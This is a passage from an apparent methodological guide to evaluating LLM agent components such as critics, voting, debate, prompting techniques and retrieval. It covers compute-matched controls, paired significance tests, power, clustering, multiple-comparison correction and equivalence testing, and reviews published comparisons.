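The studies disagree partly because they matched different quantities. Huang's and Ferreira's teams matched the number of answers, Zhang's team matched model calls, and Wunderlich's team matched estimated processing time. To see how much this choice matters, suppose a question has 150 tokens, each answer has 300, and debating agents reread the whole discussion in every round.

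For nine independent samples, the model reads 1,350 tokens and writes 2,700. Three agents debating for three rounds also write 2,700 tokens, but they read 9,450, because each agent reads 150 tokens in the first round, 1,050 in the second and 1,950 in the third. The table shows how many independent samples the control could draw for the cost of one debate.

| Measure of cost | Debate relative to nine samples | Samples for the same cost |
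|---|---|---|
| Answers written | 1.0 | 9 |
| All tokens, read and written | 3.0 | 27 |
| Money, if reading a token costs a fifth as much as writing one | 1.5 | 14 |
| Processing time, if reading a token takes a twelfth as long as writing one | 1.2 | 11 |

The ratio of one to twelve follows from Wunderlich and colleagues' formulas for their hardware. A model can read a whole prompt in one pass but has to write its answer token by token, so reading is much faster. Debate therefore looks less demanding when the budget is measured in processing time than in total tokens.

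The number of answers is a weak measure of how much output a configuration uses, because answers differ in length. In Ferreira and colleagues' corrected runs on GPQA Diamond, debating agents typically wrote only 0.6 times as many tokens as the nine samples used for voting, since they finished sooner after reading their peers' answers. Matching the number of answers had therefore let voting use more tokens. The number of model calls has the same weakness. With a reasoning model, the token count must also include thinking tokens.

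Written tokens are the fairest measure for a researcher who wants to know whether discussion produces better answers than independent work, because an equal token count means a similar amount of new reasoning on each side. A company choosing an agent should compare costs. Elapsed time also matters if a person is waiting for the reply. Voting has an advantage there because all the samples can run at once, while each round of a debate can start only after the previous one finishes.

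Prices and hardware change, so a study that reports only dollars spent or seconds taken soon becomes hard to use. If it reports tokens read and tokens written separately for each configuration, readers can calculate the cost at their own prices. Running each method at several budgets, as Wunderlich and colleagues did, also helps, because one method may be better at a small budget and another at a large one.

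### A design for the critic

Suppose that in the earlier critic example the question has 150 tokens, the draft 300, the objections 200 and the revision 300. The agent then writes 800 tokens and reads 1,250, for a total of 2,050. One independent answer uses 450 tokens, so the same total allows between four and five answers. Rounding up to five gives the control slightly more tokens than the critic, which makes a win for the critic more convincing.

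The researcher can run four configurations on the same 200 items:

| Configuration | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Baseline | writes one draft and submits it |
| Critic | receives objections to that draft, then revises it |
| Vote | writes five independent answers and submits the most common one |
| Second look | rereads the draft with a neutral note in place of the objections, then revises it |

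The baseline, the critic and the second look should all use the same stored draft, so that random variation between drafts can't affect the differences between them. The second look's neutral note should be about as long as the critic's objections. If the critic does no better than the second look, the content of its objections didn't matter. If it does no better than the vote, the developer could get the same accuracy by using the tokens to generate more answers.

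Suppose the baseline gets 125 items right, the second look 126, the critic 131 and the vote 134. The critic's objections seem useful, because the critic beats the second look by five items. The developer should still prefer the vote, which scores three items higher than the critic for about the same number of tokens. Whether gaps of three or five items on a 200-item test could be due to chance is a separate statistical question.

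Before the main run, the researcher should finalize the prompts using items outside the test set, putting equal effort into each configuration. If the critic's instructions include useful advice about the task, such as a reminder to check units, the baseline's prompt should include it too. The researcher should keep the model version, temperature, option order, tools and extraction rule the same throughout, and decide in advance how to break a tied vote. The log should record the tokens read and written and every empty, cut-off or unreadable reply.

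If the agent also has a memory, the critic's benefit may depend on it. Testing this takes four configurations: the agent with neither component, with only the critic, with only the memory, and with both.

A critic that screens for dangerous content should mainly be compared with the same agent without the critic. Voting over extra samples can't replace this screening, so that control is unnecessary. The second-look control, which gives the agent a neutral note in place of the critic's feedback, is still useful. If accuracy falls as much with the neutral note as with the safety critic, the loss comes from asking the agent to revise its draft. The developer may be able to avoid that loss by letting the critic block an answer without triggering a revision.

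## Deciding whether a difference in accuracy is real

In the 200-item example above, the critic answered five more items correctly than the second look did, and three fewer than the vote. Chance alone could produce gaps that small. The vote might have scored lower on a different 200 items, and the same agent might answer differently on a second run. To judge whether a gap is real, researchers compare it with how much accuracy varies by chance.

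The usual starting point is the method in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which treats a benchmark's items as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary population of similar questions. The researcher wants to know the accuracy over that whole population. The standard error is roughly how far a measured accuracy typically lies from this population accuracy.

### The standard error of one accuracy

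Suppose an agent would answer a share p of the population correctly. Each item then scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Since 0 and 1 equal their own squares, the average squared score is also p. The variance is the average square minus the square of the average, or p − p² = p(1 − p). Averaging n independent scores divides the variance by n, so that

standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n).

In a larger hypothetical test of the critic, with 500 items, the baseline gets 400 right. Its accuracy is 80%, with a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/500), or 1.79 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, from 76.5% to 83.5%. If researchers repeated the test many times with fresh items, about 95% of such intervals would contain the population accuracy.

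Halving the standard error takes four times as many items. *Safety Game* (2025), a study of a safety component, relied on a benchmark of 11,435 items partly for this reason. At 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.4 points on that benchmark and 2.7 points on HHH, a 221-item set that the study also used.

### The paired difference

The agent with the critic gets 410 of the same 500 items right, or 82%, with a standard error of 1.72 points. If the two configurations had answered different items, the variances would add up, and the standard error of the difference would be √(1.79² + 1.72²), or 2.48 points. But they answered the same items, so the researcher can compare them one by one:

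| | Right with critic | Wrong with critic |
|---|---|---|
| Right without critic | 370 | 30 |
| Wrong without critic | 40 | 60 |

Give each item a difference of +1 if the critic gained it, −1 if the critic lost it and 0 if the outcome stayed the same. With 40 gains and 30 losses, the average difference is 10/500, or 2.0 points. The average squared difference is 70/500, or 0.14, so the variance is 0.14 − 0.02² = 0.1396. In general, with g gains and l losses,

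paired standard error = √([(g + l)/n − ((g − l)/n)²]/n).

This gives 1.67 points, and the 95% interval for the critic's effect runs from −1.3 to +5.3 points. That range includes both zero and a gain of five points, so the test doesn't show whether the critic helps.

McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the items that changed. If the critic had no effect on average, a changed item would be as likely to be a gain as a loss. The statistic is

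(g − l)²/(g + l) = 10²/70 = 1.43,

and it has to exceed 3.84 for significance at the 5% level. With no true effect, a statistic of 1.43 or more would turn up in about 23% of tests.

Pairing narrows the interval because the same items tend to be easy or hard for both configurations. If their successes had been unrelated, about 154 items would have changed outcome instead of 70. Miller gives the variance of the difference as the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance, which measures how closely the two sets of scores move together. Without pairing, each configuration would have needed about 1,100 items for the same precision. Pairing would widen the interval only if one configuration tended to succeed where the other failed, which is unlikely for two versions of one agent.

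Readers of published results often have only the two accuracies. They can estimate the paired standard error of the difference using a rule of thumb from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compared many pairs of models. On most benchmarks, it is about as large as the standard error of one accuracy. In the critic example, the two standard errors are 1.67 and 1.79.

The net gain alone doesn't show how strong the evidence is. The critic in the opening example had 14 gains and 8 losses, a net gain of six, and an exact binomial calculation (the one used for coin tosses) gives a p-value of 0.29. A critic with six gains and no losses has the same net gain but a p-value of 0.03, so only the second result is significant at the 5% level. Large improvements can still come with many losses. *IRC-Bench* (2026), a test of recognising entities from indirect descriptions, reports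 that adding solved examples to GPT-4o's prompt gained 400 items and lost 120.

### When the benchmark is small

The factor of 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, which describes averages well when they are based on enough data. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers shouldn't rely on this approximation for benchmarks with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 items, intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95% of the time did so 92.5% of the time. The method also fails for extreme scores. For example, an agent that gets all 20 items right has a standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. Bootstrapping, which repeatedly redraws items from the test, did no better.

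For a single accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval or a simple Bayesian interval, both of which take a few lines of code. For 190 right answers out of 198, the normal interval runs from 93.2% to 98.7% and the Wilson interval from 92.2% to 97.9%. Miller accepts the normal approximation when a benchmark has many questions. Bowyer and colleagues agree that it works for thousands of items, but deliberately name no cut-off. Since their alternatives also work on large benchmarks, there is little reason to use the normal approximation when a benchmark might be too small for it.

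In a paired comparison, the number of changed items matters more than the length of the test. In the 200-item example, the critic beat the second look by five items. Even in the most favourable case, where it gained those five and lost none, the exact p-value would be 0.06. The normal interval would run from +0.3 to +4.7 points, wrongly making the gain look significant. The vote's three-item lead over the critic is even weaker evidence of a real difference. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a free Python library for comparing models on item-level results, handles this by using the exact form of McNemar's test whenever fewer than 25 items changed.

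A developer who must choose one configuration may find a Bayesian answer more useful than a p-value. With a prior that treats every possible share of gains among the changed items as equally likely, 40 gains and 30 losses give a probability of about 88% that the critic gains more than it loses. That might be reason enough to keep the critic if it cost nothing to run, but it would be weak support for a published claim.

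### How many items a comparison needs

The power of a test is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. For a two-sided test at the 5% level with 80% power, the number of items is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ²,

where δ is the smallest difference worth detecting and v is the variance of the item differences. For small effects, v is close to the share of items that change outcome. The table gives the resulting numbers, rounded.

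| Share of items that change outcome | To detect 1 point | To detect 2 points | To detect 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3,920 | 970 | 150 |
| 14% | 10,980 | 2,740 | 430 |
| 25% | 19,610 | 4,900 | 780 |

In the critic example, 14% of the items changed, so detecting a true gain of two points takes about 2,740 items. With 500, the researcher had only a 22% chance of a significant result. At the same rate of change, a researcher using GPQA Diamond's 198 items can reliably detect only differences of about seven points or more, which is more than most components add.

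The number of items needed depends on the share of changed items, which is unknown before the test, as Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026) point out in *When LLMs get significantly worse*. A pilot run on a hundred items gives a rough estimate of that share. Kübler and colleagues, who test whether compressed models lose accuracy, also suggest a way to save money when there are many variants to compare. They ran a model ten times on MMLU-Pro with some randomness and found that it was always right or always wrong on 5,604 of the 12,032 items. Dropping those items removed almost half of the test but kept 86% and 89% of the items that changed under two kinds of compression. However, a critic could correct mistakes that the baseline makes every time, so dropping consistently wrong items may remove some of the critic's best results.

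### Repeated answers and temperature

Researchers can also reduce noise by having the agent answer each item several times. Miller splits the variance of an item's score into a part that comes from the choice of items, which vary in difficulty, and a part that comes from randomness in the agent's answers. Collecting K answers per item divides the second part by K and leaves the first unchanged.

If the probability of a correct answer is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items, the variance from the items is 1/12 and the variance from the answers is 1/6. Averaging two answers per item then reduces the total variance by a third, four reduce it by half, and no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. For a paired comparison on 198 items, Miller calculates that using ten answers per item instead of one lowers the smallest detectable difference from about 13 points to 7.5. His single-answer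 figure is higher than the seven points above because he assumes that outcomes differ on far more than 14% of the items.

Measurements suggest that averaging over repeated answers often helps a lot. Wang found that randomness in the answers usually adds more noise to a paired difference than the choice of items does. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models had to be about 11 points to be significant without pairing, 8 with pairing, and between 2 and 4 with both pairing and averaging.

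The researcher should average the K scores for each item before calculating the standard error, so that 500 items answered ten times each count as 500 observations rather than 5,000. The averages can be fractions, and McNemar's test requires right-or-wrong scores, so the researcher should use the paired standard error instead. When testing the critic, the researcher should generate a new shared draft for each repetition.

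Miller advises against setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of a model's output, to zero merely to reduce variance. With this setting, each configuration needs only one run and others can reproduce it more easily, but the variance between items can rise and the accuracy can change. Suppose a model answers true-or-false items, and its probability of answering correctly ranges evenly from 0 to 1 across them. At temperature zero it always gives its likelier answer, so it is certain to get each item either right or wrong. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between items from 1/12 to 1/4. A single run at the original temperature also has a total variance of 1/4, so the researcher has gained no precision and can no longer gain any by averaging repeated runs. If the probabilities instead range from one third to 1, temperature zero raises the average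 accuracy from 67% to 75%.

Wang's results on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about short programs, fit this argument. The total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.8 and 0.2, but most of it came from variation in the answers at 0.8 and from the choice of items at 0.2.

Runs can differ even at temperature zero, because rounding errors can change a model's output. When Kübler and colleagues reran one model with exactly the same command, 1.3% of item scores changed. Switching hardware or serving software changed 2.4% to 2.8% of them. On 500 items, adding a critic that does nothing could therefore appear to change 7 to 14 outcomes. It makes sense to test the agent at the temperature people will use, with as many repetitions as the budget allows.

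### Items that belong together

The formulas so far assume that questions are independent. When several questions share a passage or are variants of one problem, an agent that misunderstands the shared material may get them all wrong, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. Miller recommends clustered standard errors, which account for this by multiplying together the deviations from the mean score of questions in the same group and adding the products to the variance. On the reading test DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was about three times the ordinary one. On RACE-H, another reading test, it was only 10% larger.

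A simpler formula helps with planning. If groups have m items and the correlation between items in a group is ρ, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) tested such predictions on school mathematics problems generated from templates. Scores had a standard deviation of 2.7 points on 100 problems from 100 templates, but 9.2 points on ten variants from each of ten templates. The correlation between variants of the same template was 0.74, so by the formula the 100 variants carried about as much information as 13 independent problems. Resampling whole templates, a common remedy, still produced 95% intervals that contained the true value only 85% of the time, because ten templates are too few to estimate well how much templates vary.

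In a comparison of two configurations, the relevant correlation is between the item differences within a group. If the critic's 500 items came in groups of five and these differences had a correlation of 0.1, the standard error would grow from 1.67 to 1.98 points. Rotations of one question's options also form a group, so researchers who use them should average over the rotations first. By contrast, Qiu shows that differences between subjects add no uncertainty when every test has the same mix of subjects, even though a formula for clusters can fit those differences very well.

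### These items or a wider population

All these intervals account for the chance that other items would have given a different result. Some researchers instead run an agent several times on the same items and report the spread of its scores, which measures only the randomness in its answers. If each configuration gave the same answers on every run, the spread would be zero and the critic's gain of 10 items in 500 would be exact for those 500 items, but the gain could still be different on other items.

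*New Report*, from the US standards institute NIST, summarises *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026). The study distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the actual questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on the wider universe of similar questions. On GPQA Diamond, the intervals for generalized accuracy were wider, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A statistical model that also estimates each question's difficulty narrowed the intervals but required more assumptions.

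Inference about only the benchmark's fixed questions is enough when those questions are the whole task, as in Wang's example of a driving test whose questions are public. A developer who wants to know whether a critic will help with future science questions needs the wider interval. Even that interval is optimistic, because GPQA Diamond is a filtered set of science questions rather than a random sample, so the result applies at best to questions chosen in a similar way.

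### Testing many components and choosing the best run

If a researcher tests five useless components at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is about 23%. With 31 variants of an agent, each tested against the bare version, the chance is about 80%. These figures assume independent tests, so they are approximate when the tests share a baseline.

Holm's correction keeps the chance of any false alarm among m tests below 5%. The researcher sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the smallest by m, the next by m − 1 and so on, and never lets an adjusted value fall below the one before it. In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), Gemini was right on 17 items that Grok got wrong, and Grok on 6 that Gemini got wrong, which gave a p-value of 0.035. This was the second smallest of four p-values, so the correction multiplied it by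 three, and the adjusted value of 0.104 was no longer significant.

Chandrahas applied the same correction to published MMLU scores for nine models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 possible pairs. One of the three was between GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 0.8 points higher. He had only the overall accuracies and couldn't compare the models item by item, so a paired analysis might find significant differences between more of them.

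Correction makes real effects harder to find. With five components, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.01, and detecting a two-point gain at that threshold takes about 4,100 items instead of 2,740. A researcher can avoid this by naming one main comparison in advance and treating the others as exploratory. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict and suits a first screening of many components. It limits the expected share of false discoveries among the components that pass, which is enough if a second test follows. In either case, Chandrahas insists that the correction should count every comparison the researcher made, including unpublished ones.

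Picking the best of several runs causes a similar error, even when no statistical test is reported. If an agent's accuracy varies from run to run with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five runs will on average be about 1.2 points above its true level, and the best of ten about 1.5. Comparing the critic's best run with a single baseline run would make this luck look like an improvement. The researcher should run both configurations the same number of times and report the average accuracy of each.

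Kübler and colleagues offer a test of the largest drop in accuracy, for cases where a component might do harm on just one of several benchmarks. The test simulates results in which every changed item is equally likely to be a gain or a loss, and records the largest standardised drop in each simulation. The largest observed drop counts as evidence of harm only if it exceeds nearly all of the simulated ones.

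### Showing that a safety component costs no accuracy

Suppose that adding a safety critic to an agent corrects its answers on 34 of the 500 items and makes its answers wrong on 36 others. Accuracy falls by 0.4 points, and McNemar's statistic is 0.06, far from significant. The critic may still reduce accuracy slightly, because 500 items are too few to detect a small loss reliably.

To support such a claim, the developer first has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would be harmless, for example two points. Equivalence testing is then used to try to reject two possibilities, that accuracy fell by at least the margin and that it rose by at least the margin. With both tests at the 5% level, this amounts to checking whether the 90% interval lies entirely within the margin. The safety critic's interval runs from −3.2 to +2.4 points, so the result doesn't establish equivalence within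 two points.

Whether two conditions count as equivalent depends heavily on the margin. In *MisconceptDialogue* (2026), a study of AI mathematics tutors, only three of 15 pairs of conditions were equivalent within five points, but all 15 were within ten. *NOLLI* (2026), a set of puzzles in English and Korean, also used a ten-point margin. Four models performed significantly differently in the two languages, by up to 4.8 points, but still counted as equivalent. With a ten-point margin, a safety critic could block one harmless question in twelve and the agent could still count as equivalent to one without the critic. Developers should therefore choose the margin before they see the results, based on how much accuracy they could accept losing.

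Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, calculated how many items such tests need. He used published item-level results for compressed models, which developers often describe as equivalent to the originals. Compression typically changed the outcome on 14% of MMLU items, as in the critic example, and by his formula a test with a two-point margin needs 2,164 items. GPQA is harder but needs only 749, because the outcome changed on a smaller share of its items. That is still more than the 448 items in the whole benchmark.

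Singh presents these sizes as giving an 80% chance of success if the true difference is zero, but his formula accounts for failure at only one end of the interval. Because the interval can cross the margin at either end, 2,164 items give about a 60% chance, and reaching 80% takes about 3,000. His number is correct for a one-sided test, which requires only that the lower end of the interval stay above −2. That is often all the developer of a safety component needs, since a gain in accuracy would be welcome. The safety critic fails this test too, because its lower end is −3.2. For a critic that changed only 3% of outcomes, about 460 items would be enough.

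### What to report

Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model was as good as the original. None came with a numerical margin set in advance or with item-by-item results for the tasks in question. Gains and losses on individual items matter even when overall accuracy doesn't change. In 145 of the comparisons he collected, both models had exactly the same accuracy, but in 128 of those they got different items right.

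A report on the 500-item test of the critic could fit in a short table. The numbers are hypothetical, and the token counts come from the earlier cost example.

| | Baseline | With critic |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 400 of 500 (80.0%) | 410 of 500 (82.0%) |
| Items gained and lost | – | 40 gained, 30 lost |
| Difference, with 95% interval | – | +2.0 points (−1.3 to +5.3) |
| Runs per item | 1 | 1 |
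| Tokens read and written per item | 450 | 2,050 |
| Unreadable answers | 3 | 5 |
| Other configurations tested | none | none |

The researcher should also publish a file with each item's identifier and its result under both configurations. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), a study of when models need tools, kept the results for each condition but didn't link them by item. It therefore couldn't use a paired test on the 5,000 problems it had already run, and it describes its finding of equivalence as only suggestive.

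## What comparisons of agent components have found

Most components that researchers have tested on multiple-choice questions change accuracy by only a few points, and some lower it. Larger gains tend to come from components that supply something the model lacked, such as room to reason or a relevant document. The apparent size of a gain also depends on how strong the baseline was.

### Eight prompting techniques

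A prompting technique is the simplest component to add, because it changes only the instructions. ReasonLab, the study by Preet and colleagues, compares eight of them:

- Direct prompting asks for the answer letter only and serves as the baseline.
- Chain-of-thought prompting adds "Let me think step by step". One variant also gives the model the role of a reliability engineer, and another asks for inductive reasoning suited to the subject.
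- Plan-and-Solve tells the model to gather information, make a plan and answer step by step.
- Self-Analogical prompting has the model write and solve practice questions first.
- Self-Generate has the model write a background document and then answer from it.
- Prompt-Repeat gives the direct prompt several times.

The ten datasets range from school science and medicine to industrial sensors. Each configuration answered each question once at temperature zero. Only 12 of the 27 configurations ran all eight techniques. The other 15, all hosted by their vendors, ran only the direct prompt. Of the 12, eight were Llama, Mistral and Granite models that reason only when prompted to, and four were open GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models that reason before every answer.

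| Technique | Eight configurations without built-in reasoning | Four configurations with built-in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 48.27% | 70.84% |
| Self-Analogical | +4.69 points | −0.37 points |
| Plan-and-Solve | +4.61 | −0.51 |
| Chain of thought | +4.41 | −0.14 |
| Chain of thought, expert role | +4.25 | −0.50 |
| Chain of thought, inductive | +3.92 | −0.17 |
| Self-Generate | −1.09 | −2.95 |
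| Prompt-Repeat | −1.15 | −0.39 |

When models ran without built-in reasoning, all five techniques that ask for reasoning helped, but the differences between them were too small to rank them. An elaborate plan did no better than one sentence asking the model to think. The gain was about four points over the direct prompt, which asks only for a letter, so these models lose roughly that much by answering immediately. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports a similar gain on MedQA, where step-by-step prompting raised a medical Llama model from 55.5% to 59.7% but took more than 30 times as long.

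No technique raised the accuracy of models with built-in reasoning. Self-Generate lowered it by almost three points, possibly because mistakes in the background document the model wrote carried over into its answers. The most likely explanation for the difference between the two groups is that built-in reasoning made the prompts redundant. The comparison doesn't prove this, because the groups contain different models and the reasoning models started more than 22 points higher, so they had less room to improve.

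Comparing the same model with reasoning on and off is a cleaner test. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's score by 12.74 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.10. Preet and colleagues checked the logs to confirm that neither model produced reasoning tokens with the setting off. They excluded an earlier GPT-5 model because it still reasoned on 18.2% of the questions with the setting off.

They conclude that turning reasoning on matters much more than giving it a larger budget. Raising the budget from 1,024 to 8,192 reasoning tokens added 0.48 to 2.10 points across four model families, and the models used on average only 7% to 20% of the larger budget. The conclusion fits GPT-5.4 but not Claude Sonnet 4. With the smaller budget, Claude used 406 reasoning tokens per question and scored 68.11%, the same as without reasoning, so its whole gain came from the larger budget.

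The p-values for the five helpful techniques are all below one in a million, but they were calculated as if the 80 pairs of model and dataset were independent observations. The eight models answered the same ten datasets, so the evidence is weaker than the p-values suggest. Preet and colleagues didn't tune any technique to a particular model, and they regard their results as lower bounds on what tuned versions could do. ReasonLab couldn't test voting or debate because each configuration answered only once.

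### Six teams against one agent

*Do More Agents Help?* (Fu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) compared six published multi-agent designs with a single agent. All seven configurations used GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, with the same tools and scoring rules. The single agent is a fairly strong baseline because it could take up to 15 steps and run Python code on most of the ten benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro.

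The teams divide the work in different ways. In LLM-Debate, agents propose answers and discuss them. In Jarvis, a controller plans the task and hands parts of it to executors. CAMEL, AutoGen and ChatEval give agents roles and rules for exchanging messages. EvoAgent generates variants of its agents' prompts and searches among them. Each configuration answered 3,302 items, including 400 from MMLU-Pro, in each of three runs.

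| Configuration | MMLU-Pro accuracy | Tokens per MMLU-Pro item | Accuracy over all ten benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 86.33% | 31,859 | 76.65% |
| EvoAgent | 85.75% | 31,844 | 79.70% |
| LLM-Debate | 79.17% | 20,833 | 74.69% |
| Jarvis | 76.67% | 5,596 | 69.32% |
| ChatEval | 70.75% | 60,306 | 74.94% |
| AutoGen | 70.17% | 22,338 | 67.89% |
| CAMEL | 60.50% | 2,538 | 68.59% |

The single agent had a higher average on MMLU-Pro than all six teams, but its small lead over EvoAgent could be due to chance. EvoAgent had more correct answers in two of the three runs, 348 to 346 and 347 to 342, and its average was lower only because of a poor third run. The other five teams trailed the single agent by 7 to 26 points, gaps too large to be due to chance.

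On MMLU-Pro, five of the six teams used fewer tokens than the single agent, which complicates the usual objection that teams win by using more tokens. EvoAgent used almost as many as the single agent, while CAMEL used only about a twelfth as many. CAMEL may have scored lower than the single agent partly because it did so little work on each question. That can't explain ChatEval's score, which was almost 16 points below the single agent's even though ChatEval used nearly twice as many tokens.

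EvoAgent scored 3.05 points higher across all ten benchmarks, with a lead of about three points in every run, and used 1.27 times as many tokens. Almost two thirds of its roughly 101 additional correct answers came from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where it gained 16 points. It lost about five points on the MATH benchmark. The overall lead is unlikely to be due to chance in which items the benchmarks contain, but a different mix of benchmarks could have erased it. LLM-Debate's results also depended on the task, and it gained almost ten points on a programming test but lost two points overall.

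Counts of changed answers help explain how a team can do worse than one of its members. In one ChatEval run on GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Fu and colleagues compared the first answer of an agent called the Math Expert with the team's final answer. On the 371 problems where the first answer was readable, the team turned 36 right answers into wrong ones and 6 wrong answers into right ones, a net loss of about eight percentage points. In one example, the agents' messages still contained the right answer, but the final output did not. Some of the loss may therefore come from how the team assembles its answer, which would be easier to fix than agents persuading one another to abandon correct answers.

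### Two reports of gains

Yun, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Graph-of-Agents*, report better results from a team of different models. Their pool has six models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, one general and the others trained for code, mathematics, biomedicine, finance and law. The system works as follows:

1. A general model reads short descriptions of the six models and picks three for the question.
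2. The three models answer, and each scores the others' answers.
3. The lower-scored models revise after reading the higher-scored answers.
4. The higher-scored models then revise after reading those revisions.
5. The system submits the top-ranked model's answer or has a general model combine all three.

The table gives results for the version that submits the top-ranked answer. The item counts for GPQA and MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance questions, are inferred from the reported percentages.

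| Benchmark | Items | General model alone | Voting | Graph-of-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 2,850 | 77.6% | 78.0% | 79.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2,100 | 53.9% | 54.1% | 54.8% |
| GPQA | 198 | 32.8% | 36.4% | 40.0% |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 55.2% | 55.7% | 60.0% |

Yun and colleagues give no error bars. The standard error of a single accuracy score is about 0.8 points on MMLU, 1.1 on MMLU-Pro and 3.5 on GPQA, so the leads over voting on these three tests could easily be due to chance. The 4.3-point lead on MedMCQA is much more convincing, since the standard error there is also about 0.8 points.

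The comparison doesn't use equal compute. Graph-of-Agents makes 11 or 12 model calls per question, while the voting control apparently had only six answers. Yun and colleagues stress that their system uses less compute than mixture-of-agents, which needed 19 calls and almost three times as many tokens, but voting is the more demanding comparison. Of the settings they tried, the defaults also gave the best results on MMLU-Pro and GPQA. If they chose the defaults based on those results, the scores are inflated by luck.

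The three-agent system's gain over voting nearly disappears with a stronger model. When every agent was GPT-4o, a single answer scored 47.5% on GPQA, voting 54.3% and the three-agent system 55.1%, which is less than two questions better than voting. An eight-agent system called DyLAN scored 58.9%. Yun and colleagues write that their three agents did better than DyLAN, which is true on a programming test and on a sample of just 100 MedMCQA questions, but not on GPQA.

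Choosing a ready-made role for each question needs less computation. *LLM Agents Factory* (Belov, Kovtun and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to write more than 20,000 agent profiles by combining 691 Wikipedia categories with 40 roles, such as planner or tutor. A search program finds the profile closest to the question, and the answering model, GPT-OSS 120B, receives it as part of its instructions.

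On 2,070 MMLU questions, accuracy rose from 81.9% without a profile to 82.3% with one, a difference of about eight questions. On 39,185 BIG-bench items it rose from 84.7% to 85.6%, and on BBH it stayed at 68.5%. The profiles added little to the token count, so extra compute doesn't explain the gain on BIG-bench.

Belov and colleagues report that z-tests confirmed their accuracy differences, but this can't be right for the MMLU comparison against no profile, where an ordinary two-sample z-test on their figures gives a p-value of about 0.74. The BIG-bench gain easily passes the same test, but it may be somewhat too high because the table gives each method's best configuration on each benchmark. The retrieved profiles didn't cause the losses that randomly varied personas caused in Ferreira and colleagues' small models, perhaps because the profiles matched the subject or because the model was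 stronger.

### Retrieval in medical question answering

Retrieval-augmented generation searches a collection of documents for passages related to the question and adds them to the prompt. Unlike a role or a discussion, it can give the model a fact it never learned. Medical questions are a good test of this because they require a lot of specialist knowledge.

Buskila (2026), in *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, ran a well-controlled test on all 1,273 questions in MedQA's US test set. He compared two 4-billion-parameter models, the general model Gemma 3 and MedGemma, a version trained further on medical material. Each model answered with and without three passages from a collection that contained explanations of other exam questions, but not those questions or their options. The intervals below are calculated from his counts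 of changed items.

| Model | Without passages | With passages | Gained | Lost | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 46.4% | 47.3% | 156 | 145 | +0.9 points (−1.8 to +3.5) |
| MedGemma | 53.3% | 51.4% | 124 | 148 | −1.9 points (−4.4 to +0.7) |

Retrieval produced no significant gain in either model, while medical training added 6.8 points. Retrieved passages changed more than a fifth of the outcomes in each model, but they introduced about as many errors as they corrected. For the general model, the confidence interval still allows a gain from retrieval of up to 3.5 points.

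Buskila suggests several explanations that his experiment can't separate. Exam questions often require a diagnosis from several findings, which no single passage supplies. The collection may have been poor, and such small models may not use three extra passages well. MedGemma may also have learned much of the material in training.

In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (Kim, Sohn and colleagues, 2025), 18 medical experts judged retrieved passages and free-text answers for 200 medical questions, half from patients and half in the style of the US licensing exam. Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant, and 15% for the exam questions. Together, the 16 passages retrieved for each question covered only a third of the statements needed for a correct answer. GPT-4o used about half of the relevant passages it received, and Llama-3.1-8B used about a quarter. Both models'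 answers were less factual and less complete with retrieval than without it.

These figures help explain why a gain from retrieval may be hard to detect. Suppose a baseline scores 60% and missing knowledge causes 35% of its errors, as in the sample of GPT-4o's mistakes on MMLU-Pro. If the passages cover a third of the missing facts and the model uses half of those, retrieval corrects about 6% of the errors and adds 2.3 points. This rough estimate combines numbers from different tests and ignores the correct answers that irrelevant passages cause the model to get wrong.

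*Decisions by Discrimination* (2026) points out that retrieval for multiple-choice questions often returns background that could support several options, because it usually selects passages by their general similarity to the question. A passage on treating pneumonia, for example, may mention all four antibiotics listed as options, but the model needs the detail that rules out three of them.

Better retrieval can raise scores substantially. When Kim and colleagues filtered out irrelevant passages and rewrote the search queries, Llama-3.1-8B improved by 12% on MedMCQA and 8.2% on MedXpertQA, a harder medical test. GPT-4o improved by 3.4% and 6.6% on the same tests. *Iterative Multimodal Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model's average score on four medical benchmarks rose from 72.8% to 78.6%. Its MedQA score rose by 8.0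 points on the same 1,273 questions that Buskila used.

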